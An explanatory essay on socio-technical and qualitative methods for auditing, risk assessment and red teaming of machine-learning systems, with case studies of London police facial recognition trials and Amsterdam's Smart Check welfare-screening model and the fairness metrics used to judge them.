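# Socio-technical and qualitative approaches to auditing, risk assessment and red teaming of machine-learning systems

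## What auditing, risk assessment and red teaming are, and what "socio-technical" means

Auditing, risk assessment and red teaming are ways of finding out whether a machine-learning system is fit to use. Most of this work is technical evaluation, which measures properties of the model such as its error rates, its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and how often attacks on it succeed. A socio-technical approach examines the model together with the people, organisations and rules around it. It often relies on qualitative methods, which gather evidence that is not mainly numerical from sources such as interviews, observation and documents.

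A model can pass its test and still fail in use. For example, some American courts use a pretrial risk score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date, and judges see it as a recommendation. Its developer can promise that racial disparity in treatment will stay under a stated limit at certain thresholds, the scores above which a defendant counts as medium or high risk. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) points out that judges make the actual decisions and follow such scores inconsistently. Suppose the tool rates 30 in every 100 defendants as high risk in each of two racial groups, so it passes the test. If judges then detain everyone with a high score in one group but only half of those with a high score in the other, 30 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second will await trial in jail. Rerunning the test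 on the model will not reveal this disparity.

### The three practices and where they came from

An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria, and is done by someone who can report the findings to others. A risk assessment is a structured judgement of what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it is, and who would be harmed. Red teaming means trying to make a system or organisation fail, to find its weaknesses before others do.

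| Practice | Question | Typical evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Does this meet the criteria? | Test results, records, interviews with staff, site visits | A finding that others can act on |
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong, and for whom? | Past incidents, expert judgement, analysis of the design and its use | A list of risks in order of concern, with measures against them |
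| Red teaming | How could someone make this fail? | Attempted attacks and their results | Examples of failure, ideally with the steps to repeat them |

Modern auditing grew out of company accounts. In 1844 the British Parliament required the directors of joint-stock companies to give investors audited statements, because shareholders needed a check on managers they could not watch. Since the 1950s, social scientists have also used "audit" to mean a field experiment in which researchers send out people or applications that differ in one characteristic and compare how others treat them. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs. CVs with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to get a callback than similar ones with black-sounding names.

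Both meanings of "audit" are still used in machine learning, which causes a lot of confusion. An auditor in the accounting tradition asks to see a company's procedures, and so needs its cooperation. In the experimental tradition, an auditor can often feed inputs to a system from outside and compare the outputs without permission. This can establish a disparity, but it is a poor way to find out which decision inside the company produced it.

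Risk assessment comes from safety engineering. In industries that handled hazardous materials, engineers would split a process into parts, ask how each could fail, and treat the sum of the answers as an assessment of the whole. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, recount why the profession moved on: where software and people interact with a lot of freedom, harm can come from the interactions, and checking parts one at a time misses it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws the practical consequence for AI. If human, material, technical and social components produce harm jointly, then training staff or changing an office procedure is as much a way of reducing risk as retraining a model. (Courts also call their scoring tools "risk assessments". There the tool assesses a person; the practice described here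 assesses the tool.)

Red teaming takes its name from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. Computer security specialists adopted the term for staged break-ins, which may target the software, the staff or physical entry to the building, and developers of language models adopted it later. Red teamers need some idea of what counts as a failure before they can look for one. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) therefore treats red teaming as a practice that both defines harm and tests for it.

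A red team can use a risk assessment to decide where to attack, and an audit can include the red team's results. The practices differ most when they find no problems. A system can pass an audit because an audit has criteria, but a red team that finds no weakness has established only that its members did not find one with the time and access they had.

### "Socio-technical": from the coal face to AI policy

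A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and routines that determine what it does in practice. The term comes from research on coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research body in London, was looking for ways of working that could raise British output without much new equipment. In the newly nationalised mines, productivity had not kept pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent.

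Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, gives a first-hand account of what followed. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found a seam where small groups of men swapped jobs and shifts with very little supervision. Absence and accidents were low, and output was high. Elsewhere in the pit, where mechanised "longwall" working had divided the job into one task per man and supervisors coordinated the tasks, the industry's usual problems were obvious. The men said they had based the new arrangement on the small self-managing teams that worked the mines before machines.

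Trist concluded that the machinery had not determined how work was organised. Engineers had organised work in whatever way a technology seemed to require, and managers had then tried to make up for the harm to workers with better conditions or friendlier supervision. Trist proposed treating people and equipment as one system, in which output and job satisfaction both depend on how well the two fit together.

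Recent retellings of this story differ from Trist's. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf (2024) write that a mine owner asked the Tavistock researchers why new machinery was failing to pay off. Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) give much the same account in *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*. In Trist's version, the state owned the mines, the researchers were unwelcome at the coal face under the National Coal Board's name, and they got in through Bamforth to study something that was going well. Trist's version is probably more reliable because he was there, though he wrote it some thirty years later. It also makes clearer how the researchers learned what was wrong at the ordinary faces, which was by comparing them with one that worked.

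The idea spread from management theory to the study of how people use computers, and then to science and technology studies, a field that examines how social life shapes technical work. Chen and Metcalf's May 2024 brief usefully summarizes what it now means in AI policy. They describe it as an empirical method for observing how technologies operate in a wider setting, and stress that it complements technical analysis, since someone still has to check that the code works. They ask three questions about any system: what surrounds the technology, what problem it can actually solve, and what inequalities of power are in play.

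Their example for the question about power is GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI needed labelled examples of toxic text to limit the model's toxic output, so it hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya, whose poorly paid workers read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. Testing only the model's output would measure the reduction in toxicity but miss these working conditions.

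The word "sociotechnical" is sometimes used only as a label. Mehrotra and colleagues searched three academic databases in October 2024, found 1,525 articles, and have begun to classify how they use the term. Some use it critically, to question who holds power over a technology. Some try to apply the idea in design and auditing. Others use it instrumentally, to make a technical product look legitimate, for instance by adding a checklist of social considerations at the end. The results are preliminary and don't include counts, so they don't establish how common this last use is. They are still reason enough to judge a report by which people, rules and routines it covers rather than by its label.

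*Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025) makes a related criticism of tools. Software that searches a dataset for bias is useful, but it does not address some of the barriers to responsible practice that Ruster draws from the literature, such as organisational culture and staff who lack the power to act.

### Five abstraction traps

Programmers use abstraction, describing a component by its inputs and outputs and leaving out the rest. Selbst and colleagues argue that this habit leads to errors when the goal is fairness, because fairness is a property of the court or employer that uses a tool, not of the tool itself. They name five such errors.

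- The framing trap is modelling less than the whole system that has to be fair. The developer of the pretrial score leaves out the judge.
- The portability trap is moving a tool into a social setting that it does not fit. French-made generators and light bulbs failed in West Africa, where their engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or pay for electricity.
- The formalism trap is taking a formula for the full meaning of a contested idea. Firing someone because of race is illegal and firing the same person for another reason may be legal, so a measure of outcomes alone cannot tell the two apart.
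- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the people and institutions that receive it. A sentencing score that predicts reoffending may lead judges to put dangerousness ahead of rehabilitation, because only dangerousness comes with a number.
- The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be a technology. Under a 2016 US law, home-care aides whom Medicaid pays (the public health insurance for people on low incomes) must log their work in an app that tracks their location; Chen and Metcalf report that it burdened the aides and made care worse.

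Selbst and colleagues make arguments and illustrate them, but they do not measure how often developers fall into each trap or how much harm results. An obvious objection is that context has no clear limit. Judges respond to elections, crime reporting affects elections, and an examiner who traces every such influence will never finish. Selbst and colleagues concede that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They advise drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social one, and saying openly where the guarantee stops.

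That is modest enough to follow, but it makes results less general. A fairness guarantee that accounts for how one court's judges behave holds only for that court, so the next court needs its own study. Much of the appeal of technical evaluation is that a developer can run it once and quote the result everywhere.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort evaluations of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) by what the evaluator examines.

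At the capability layer, the evaluator tests the model and its technical parts, including the training data. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator studies what happens when particular people use the system for particular purposes. At the systemic impact layer, the evaluator studies effects on institutions, the economy or the environment, some of which appear only once the system is widely used.

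Misinformation is their running example. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. A psychological experiment can measure whether those statements mislead people, which depends on who reads them, in what setting, and whether the application marks its content as synthetic. Experiments with individual users can't settle whether trust in shared media declines, because that also depends on factors such as whether a society has institutions that check facts and publish authoritative information.

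The layers are in no order of time or importance, and one exercise can provide evidence about more than one. For example, a red team's success rate is evidence about capability, while the difficulty the attackers had is evidence about human interaction, because it indicates how easily someone with bad intentions could use the system.

The group collected every safety evaluation of generative AI it knew of, up to 10 October 2023. Most tested the capability layer, and three quarters tested text. The range was narrow even in the better-covered areas. Of 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, about one in six looked at bias linking occupations to one of two genders. Those counts describe the field as it was three years ago, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among data labelers, restates the scheme unchanged.

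Weidinger and colleagues' three layers don't include a separate one for the deployer, the organisation that uses a system. They place local settings such as a hospital under systemic impact, alongside labour markets and political polarisation. Trist also divided socio-technical study into three levels, but his were the work group, the whole organisation and society at large. Someone auditing a police force or a welfare office will spend most of their time studying the organisation itself, so Trist's division will help them more.

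### What qualitative methods can show

Interviews show how people understand a system and why they act as they do. The Tavistock researchers could have seen from production figures that the unusual seam was doing well, but needed to talk to the miners to learn that they had rebuilt an older way of working. Researchers usually analyse interviews by labelling passages and grouping the labels into themes, a procedure called thematic analysis, though two analysts may not arrive at the same themes. Interviews are limited because people report only what they remember and are willing to say.

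Observers can notice things that people don't think to mention. Wellcome Collection's *National Coal Board (NCB)*, a catalogue entry for the institute's papers, records that the institute's researchers embedded themselves in mining workplaces, on and off, over eight years. Chen and Metcalf describe a more recent study of SepsisWatch, a machine-learning tool at Duke University Hospital that helps staff identify sepsis, a life-threatening condition that is hard to diagnose. The designers had planned around physicians, but the researchers found that nurses and technicians did most of the work of interpreting the tool and dealing with the disruption it caused. However, an observer sees only a few places for a limited time, and people may behave differently when a stranger is present.

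Documents such as contracts, manuals, minutes and pay rules show what an organisation promised, required and knew, and when. They are good evidence of what it intended, but much weaker evidence of what people actually did.

Consultation means asking the people a system will affect what they need, what they fear and what they would accept, while someone can still change the decision. It can reveal harms the designers never listed and raise the question of whether to build the system at all. Chen and Metcalf, for example, suggest that lawmakers might have asked Medicaid patients about their care before requiring an app. The value of consultation depends heavily on who is invited and whether anyone has to act on the answers.

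"Qualitative" describes the kind of evidence an examiner uses, while "socio-technical" describes what the examiner is looking at, so work can be qualitative without being socio-technical. For example, someone who reads two hundred chatbot replies to worried patients and notes where the tone turns dismissive is doing qualitative work on a model's output without studying any organisation.

The Tavistock group used statistics to study whole workplaces. *Alternative Work Organizations*, which Trist, Higgin and colleagues revised from chapters of their 1963 book, compares two coal faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men shared one pay packet equally and rotated through the tasks.

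| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Absence, share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Face time spent outside the main tasks | 32% | under 1% |
| Output, share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The output figures already allow for the conventional face's poorer haulage. The time figures partly explain the gap. Of the 32 per cent, 25 points were work that one group had made for another. Cuttermen, whose pay depended on the yards they cut, left coal behind for the next shift to dig out. Managers had recommended this seam to the researchers as very normal, and at first they did not believe that how the team was organised could be the cause.

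Trist and colleagues compared only one coal face of each kind, so they claim to have established the direction of the effect but not its size. They expect that the best conventional faces would outproduce the weakest composite ones. The composite team had also chosen its own members, so some of the difference may come from who joined.

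## Police facial recognition in Britain: laboratory tests and observation in the control room

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of photographs of people the police want to find. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) tried it on ten occasions between 2016 and 2019, and two teams studied the last six. The Met's own evaluators measured how the software performed, while Pete Fussey, a sociologist, and Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer, both at the University of Essex, studied how the police used it. The two teams agreed on a common set of figures, so any disagreement was about what the figures meant.

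For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six deployments from beginning to end, mostly from the control room. They also attended briefings and debriefings, read the Met's legal and planning documents, and interviewed officers, regulators and campaigners. The Met did not refuse any request to speak to its staff and chose not to use its right of reply. The researchers arrived after the fourth deployment, too late to study why the Met had decided to test the system on the public rather than on volunteers.

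### From a face to a stop

A live system works in five steps.

1. Cameras on poles or on the roof of a van film people walking towards them. The software finds each face and converts it into a digital signature, a set of numbers that describes the face.
2. The software compares that signature with the signature of every photograph on the watchlist, and gives each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1.
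3. If a score reaches the threshold, the system sends an alert that shows the two pictures side by side. The Met used a threshold of 0.55, the manufacturer's recommended setting, at all six deployments.
4. An officer in the control room looks at the pictures and decides, on the balance of probability, whether they show the same person. Fussey and Murray call this adjudication.
5. If the officer accepts the match, the control room radios a description to colleagues in the street. They try to find the person and check who it is, from an identity document or with a mobile fingerprint scanner.

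The score measures similarity, so 0.55 doesn't mean a 55 per cent chance that the match is right. A higher threshold produces fewer and more reliable alerts, but lets more wanted people walk past undetected. Where to set the threshold depends on how many wrong stops the police will accept for each extra wanted person they find, which can't be determined by testing the software.

The fourth step matters in law as well as in practice. The Data Protection Act 2018 prevents the police from making a significant decision about someone based solely on automated processing, unless a law specifically allows it, so the officer is supposed to exercise real judgement.

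### Forty-two alerts

The six deployments, two each at Stratford, Soho and Romford, produced 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray leave out three that came before officers were in place to respond and one that repeated an earlier alert for the same person, which leaves 42. Officers judged 16 of these not credible and took no action. They tried to stop the other 26 people, lost four of them in the crowd, and completed 22 identity checks. Eight of the people checked were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not.

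When officers stopped someone because of an alert, they had the right person 8 times in 22 (36 per cent). Of all 42 alerts, 8 (19 per cent) ended in a confirmed identification.

Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected, or of the four who got away, so Fussey and Murray warn against concluding from the second figure that 81 per cent of the alerts were wrong. The share of correct alerts was between 19 per cent, if all 20 of those alerts were wrong, and 67 per cent (28 of 42), if all 20 were right. The true share is probably much nearer 19 per cent, because some of the rejected alerts had matched a man with a woman or people of different ethnicities.

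### What to divide by

The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch said at the time that 98 per cent of police facial recognition matches across the country were false, a figure that was widely quoted. It was calculated by dividing false alerts by all alerts. Others who evaluated the technology objected that false alerts should be divided by the number of faces scanned, which gives a far smaller figure. For the software of that period, this was about 0.1 per cent, or one false alert for every 1,000 passers-by, according to *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute.

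Both calculations can be correct for the same software on the same day. Suppose 10,000 people walk past the cameras and five of them are on the watchlist. Mansfield reports that the older software recognised about 72 per cent of the people it should have, so it would find about four of the five. At one false alert per 1,000 faces, it would also wrongly flag ten people, who make up 0.1 per cent of the crowd and 71 per cent of the 14 alerts. If fifty people on the watchlist walked past instead, the software would find 36 of them and still wrongly flag ten others, so only 22 per cent of its alerts would be wrong. The share of alerts that are wrong therefore depends heavily on how many people on the watchlist walk past, which the developer can't control.

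| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts ÷ faces scanned | About 0.1% | How likely is someone who isn't on the watchlist to set off an alert? |
| Alerts officers rejected ÷ all alerts | 16 of 42 (38%) | How often did officers disagree with the software? |
| Wrong people stopped ÷ completed stops | 14 of 22 (64%) | When officers stop someone after an alert, how often is it the wrong person? |
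| Confirmed identifications ÷ all alerts | 8 of 42 (19%) | How often does an alert lead the police to someone on the list? |

A developer comparing two versions of the software needs the first calculation, while a police commander who has to justify stopping people in the street needs the third. An academic review of a similar trial in South Wales used the second, counting a match as a false positive whenever an officer rejected it. This assumes that the officer's judgement is correct, which is hard to defend given that 14 of the 22 matches that officers in London accepted and could check were wrong.

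None of these figures covers wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert, because in a live operation nobody knows they were there. To estimate how often the system misses people, an evaluator has to put known faces in the crowd. The Met did this on a small scale with a separate list of its own staff, and the National Physical Laboratory later did it with several hundred volunteers.

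### What the researchers saw in the control room

Officers were told at every briefing that an alert alone did not establish anyone's identity. They still accepted the first seven alerts they could act on, six of which were wrong. They first overruled the software midway through the third deployment, when it matched someone with a much older woman. After that, they rejected alerts more often.

Fussey and Murray call the underlying pattern a "presumption to intervene" and trace it to particular habits. Control room staff sometimes radioed a description while they were still deciding whether the match was credible. This gave them time to think and gave the street team a chance to keep the person in sight, but officers attempted a stop every time. At Romford, the officers in the van adopted a rule of intervening whenever they disagreed about a match. Two earlier briefings probably contributed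 to the presumption. At one, an officer said the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

The handheld devices that street officers carried at Romford had a similar effect. The Met's written plan described them as a second check on the control room's decisions. In practice, the devices received alerts at the same moment as the control room and also displayed possible matches that scored below the threshold. Street officers never rejected a control room decision to stop someone, but they frequently overruled decisions not to, so the second check only added stops. At the last deployment, street officers made the decisive choice to stop someone at least five times. Two of the people they stopped were wanted, and three were misidentified.

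Those two arrests reasonably support the police side, as does a case in Soho. After a match there, one officer ran out of the van while a colleague was still studying the pictures and concluding that the ages didn't fit. The person was wanted, and this was the day's only confirmed identification. Fussey and Murray reply that officers who had trusted the software that much all day would have been wrong nearly every time, because officers rejected or were unable to confirm each of the remaining alerts.

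Where officers stood also affected how much time the control room had to think. At Stratford they waited under the cameras or a few metres behind them, so the control room had only seconds before a flagged person reached them. When officers stood further away, the control room had longer, but the street team lost track of people. When radios and tablets failed, staff had to work from verbal descriptions, such as a woman in a black coat with a fur hood, which could have fitted many people on the coldest day of the winter.

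The watchlists also contained outdated information. Officers built them by copying records by hand between databases that updated at different rates, and finished the Soho list nearly two weeks before they used it. The Met had promised in its published data protection assessment to review each list within two days of a deployment, but dropped the promise before Romford. In Soho, the system correctly matched a person listed for serious violence, but more recent national police records showed the person as wanted only for malicious communications, which probably would not have been serious enough for the list. At Romford, it correctly matched a 15-year-old boy whose case the justice system had already dealt with, and matched him again when he walked back that afternoon.

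Both of these are among the eight verified correct matches. An accuracy test would count them as successes because the software matched the faces correctly, but in at least a quarter of the correct matches the police were acting on out-of-date information.

Some people tried to avoid the cameras. At Stratford, officers were told in a briefing that turning back was not suspicious in itself, but also that it was evidence that the system was disrupting crime. Later, at Romford, they were told to use their discretion. On the first day there, officers made eight arrests, only two of them resulting from camera alerts. Four of the others were of people who had avoided the cameras. One of these people had lowered a hood to hide their face and turned out to be on the watchlist, and the other three were arrested for drug offences. Another man was fined £90 for a public order offence after a confrontation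 that began when he covered his face. The arrests occupied so many officers that the Met ended the trial early.

The Met described the public's consent as essential to the trials, but anyone at Stratford who wanted to avoid the cameras had to take an 18-minute detour or pay to go through the Underground station. Somebody who turns back never gets a similarity score, so a study of the software's output would miss the consequences for them.

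Six days of observation and 22 completed stops are too few to estimate how often police generally overrule their colleagues or stop people who turn away, and the officers knew that researchers were watching. Accounts also conflict. The Met said it had stopped nobody for avoiding the cameras in Soho, but Big Brother Watch's director described seeing officers check the identity of a young man with a scarf over his face. The evidence for the presumption to intervene is stronger than these numbers alone would make it, because the researchers saw how the timing of radio messages and the rule for split opinions produced it.

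### The laboratory's test of 2022

The software has improved a lot since then. Mansfield tested a later version, which the Met and South Wales Police were using, with data collected in July and August 2022. About 400 volunteers, mostly film extras but also some police cadets, mixed with the crowd at four live deployments in central London and one in Cardiff. They walked past the cameras about ten times each on average, scanning a barcode each time to record when they passed.

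The laboratory then replayed the video through the software. To measure correct recognition, it put the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist. To measure false alerts, it used a list of 178,000 police custody photographs of other people, balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups. The list was far longer than any the police had used, because false alerts on a normal list would have been too rare to study.

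| Threshold | Listed volunteers recognised | False alerts per face, estimated for a list of 10,000 | Volunteers falsely matched on the long list (Asian / Black / White) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | Under 0.004% | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | Under 0.004% | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.60, accepting less clear faces | 89% | 0.017% | 4 / 3 / 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.027% | 4 / 11 / 0 |
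| 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | 8 / 22 / 3 |

At the default threshold of 0.60, with the settings that accept less clear faces, the software recognised 89 per cent of the people it should have and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. The older version recognised 72 per cent and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 with shorter watchlists. The proportions of right and wrong stops in the Essex report therefore do not describe the current software. The test does not update the findings about officers, because Mansfield deliberately excluded their judgement.

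The scores that Fussey and Murray list for the four deployments in Soho and Romford suggest that a higher threshold would have prevented most of the wrong stops there, but would also have missed two correct identifications. At the Met's threshold of 0.55, these deployments produced 37 of the 42 alerts in the analysis, including all eight correct identifications and nine of the wrong stops. At 0.60, only nine alerts would have remained, including six of the eight correct identifications and one of the nine wrong stops. The numbers are small, however, and officers' handheld devices displayed lower scores anyway.

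### What seven false matches can show

Mansfield judged the live system equitable at a threshold of 0.60, meaning it treated demographic groups in broadly the same way. One of the study's criteria was that any difference between groups should not be statistically significant. With the settings that accept less clear faces, the software falsely matched seven volunteers at that threshold. In 2025 Fussey objected that a handful of false positives could not show an absence of bias.

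A rough calculation supports the objection. Black volunteers made 29 per cent of the walks, so if the software treated everyone equally, about two of the seven people it falsely matched would be Black. The difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if five or more were Black. If the software were twice as likely to flag a Black passer-by wrongly as anyone else, the expected share of Black people among the false matches would rise to 45 per cent. Even then, fewer than five of the seven would be Black about 85 per cent of the time, and the test would miss the doubled risk. It would miss a tripled risk about two times in three.

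The roughly 4,000 recorded walks don't solve this, because only about 400 people made them, and a face that resembles a stranger's photograph once is likely to do so again. The twelve false alerts at 0.60 came from those same seven people.

The seven cases also offer weak evidence in the other direction. None of them was White, although White volunteers made 45 per cent of the walks. If the risk were equal across groups, that would happen about 1.5 per cent of the time. The evidence is weak because anyone who picks a comparison after seeing the results can usually find a striking one. At lower thresholds, however, there are enough cases to show a clear pattern. At 0.56, 22 of the 33 people falsely matched were Black, and Mansfield reports that chance is very unlikely to explain the imbalance.

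Mansfield also estimated false alert rates for a typical Met watchlist, using still photographs of the volunteers. At a setting of 0.60, the estimates are about one in 4,300 for Black men, one in 4,600 for Asian men and one in 4,700 for Black women, but below one in 10,000 for Asian women, White women and White men. These rates differ at least twofold at the setting Mansfield called equitable, and a difference of that size would usually go undetected in a sample of seven cases.

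A better defence of the result is that false alerts at 0.60 are so rare that few people in any group experience one. At a rate of one in 6,000, a day when 35,000 people pass would produce about six false alerts. Mansfield recommends a threshold of 0.60 or above partly for this reason, and treats a difference between groups as acceptable if it hardly affects outcomes. But "fair" can reasonably mean either that errors are few or that they fall equally on all groups, and officials who claim that errors fall equally need evidence of that.

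### The Police National Database: a threshold raised and lowered again

British police also use a different system to search the Police National Database after a crime. An officer submits a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and the system looks for similar faces among more than 19 million custody photographs. Mansfield's findings on live recognition don't apply to this system.

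In Mansfield's test of retrospective searches, the software used by the Met and South Wales Police put the right person at the top of the list every time. Mansfield called it equitable because this held for every demographic group. However, the test included only searches for people whose photographs were in the collection, and it ran without a threshold. Without a threshold, a search for someone who isn't in the collection will still return the nearest lookalikes.

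In early December 2025 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, published the National Physical Laboratory's results for the national system. The differences between demographic groups were much larger than in the live test. The system misidentified Black people, Asian people and women at significantly higher rates than White men, and at certain settings it produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women.

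Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports from internal documents that police chiefs had known about the bias for over a year, since an earlier laboratory review reached them in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for matches. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed its order the following month. Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell the journalists what threshold the police were using.

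Three quarters of the searches that used to produce a lead no longer did. How many crimes went unsolved as a result depends on how many of the lost leads were genuine suspects rather than lookalikes, and Wilding and Boffey report no figure for this. Laboratory tests could measure the bias at each threshold, but establishing that the police had tried a less biased setting, and why they gave it up, required documents.

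The Home Office replied that people are involved at every step and that trained officers review the results before anyone acts on them. The council's documents record no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches up to November 2025, but it isn't known how many people police have questioned because of a false match. The Essex observations are only a limited reason to be careful about relying on human review, since an officer searching a database after a crime doesn't have to decide before a suspect walks away. Fussey responded that the episode raises the question of whether the technology is useful only to people who accept its biases.

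### The position in late 2026

The Home Office told the journalists in December 2025 that it had bought a replacement algorithm with "no statistically significant bias" and expected it to be in operation during 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), an announcement of 4 November, now says that forces can begin to roll it out in 2027. It also makes a stronger claim, that the algorithm is "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". As the seven false matches show, a test that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small to find one, so the support for this claim depends on how many false matches the testers had.

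Live facial recognition cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime. He says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. They didn't arrest him, so a count of wrongful arrests would not include him. In December 2025 he was pursuing a legal challenge against the Met.

In 2019 Fussey and Murray concluded that no law explicitly authorised live facial recognition, and that a court might well find the Met's trials unlawful. The government now says it will write a specific law that allows police to use the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present. It also plans compulsory independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government will legislate through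 the Police Reform Bill, and that the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards.

Meanwhile, the police are expanding their use of the technology. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, and that the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people who passed. These figures don't show how many people the police stopped by mistake. The Home Office says crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the previous year, but it gives no comparison with similar places that had no cameras, so it is unclear whether the cameras caused the fall. The Met planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, while Big Brother Watch urged it to wait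 for Parliament.

At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, the police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Even if the software identified all 86 correctly, the police stopped 79 people without arresting them for a breach. Whether that is a good use of police powers depends on the purpose of the watchlist, however accurate the software is.

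On 27 November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International (2026), citing the BBC, reported that the Met had begun a six-month trial of facial recognition on the mobile devices of 100 officers. The laboratory also tested this kind of use. For people whose photographs were in the collection, the software put the right person first in every search. It worked without a threshold at that time. Mansfield calculated that a threshold of 0.66 would have lost five correct results in about 1,100 searches, but the officer would have seen no suggested match for a volunteer who was not in the collection, apart from a pair of identical twins. Given what street officers did at Romford with devices that showed them every near match, the Met's choice of threshold may matter more in this trial than the accuracy of the software.

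## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: fairness metrics and the advice to stop

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed and tested Smart Check, a machine-learning model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. To define fairness, city officials had to decide what to divide false positives by, a question that had also split opinion on police facial recognition. They also consulted a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, which advised them to stop the project.

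Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the scandal that gave the officials good reason to be careful. It brought down the Dutch government in 2021, after the state had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most of those accused were migrants or the children of migrants.

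Independent evaluations of the systems that public bodies use are still rare, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency. Amsterdam was unusually open and gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back totals. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports presents the results and acknowledges that its journalists had to trust the totals and that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier analysis.

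### What the model predicted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and the applicant may have to wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworkers' first screening and send investigators fewer applications, a larger share of which contained errors.

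The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The final version did not use gender, nationality or age, and the city tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from the features, so that staff could see what raised a score. The model labelled any application that scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy". According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the case deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

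The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. The model therefore predicted what Amsterdam's investigators would conclude, which may differ from whether someone had committed fraud.

*Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, Weerts's (2026) study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains how such a label can discriminate. People whose first language isn't Dutch may make more mistakes on forms. If the label doesn't separate mistakes from deliberate fraud, a model trained on it will select these people more often. Weerts adds that whether a group's higher rate is real or a product of poor labelling (a question of construct validity) can't be determined from the dataset alone. Answering that requires studying how the labels came about.

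### One model, four answers

Lighthouse Reports published four fairness measures for the original model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch citizenship. The number of people behind each measure can be worked out from the percentages. For every 1,000 applicants in each group, rounded, the results were:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and investigation-worthy | 209 | 354 |
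| Flagged, but not investigation-worthy | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but investigation-worthy | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, and not investigation-worthy | 393 | 226 |

The four measures use these same counts but divide them differently.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
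| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all who were not investigation-worthy | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

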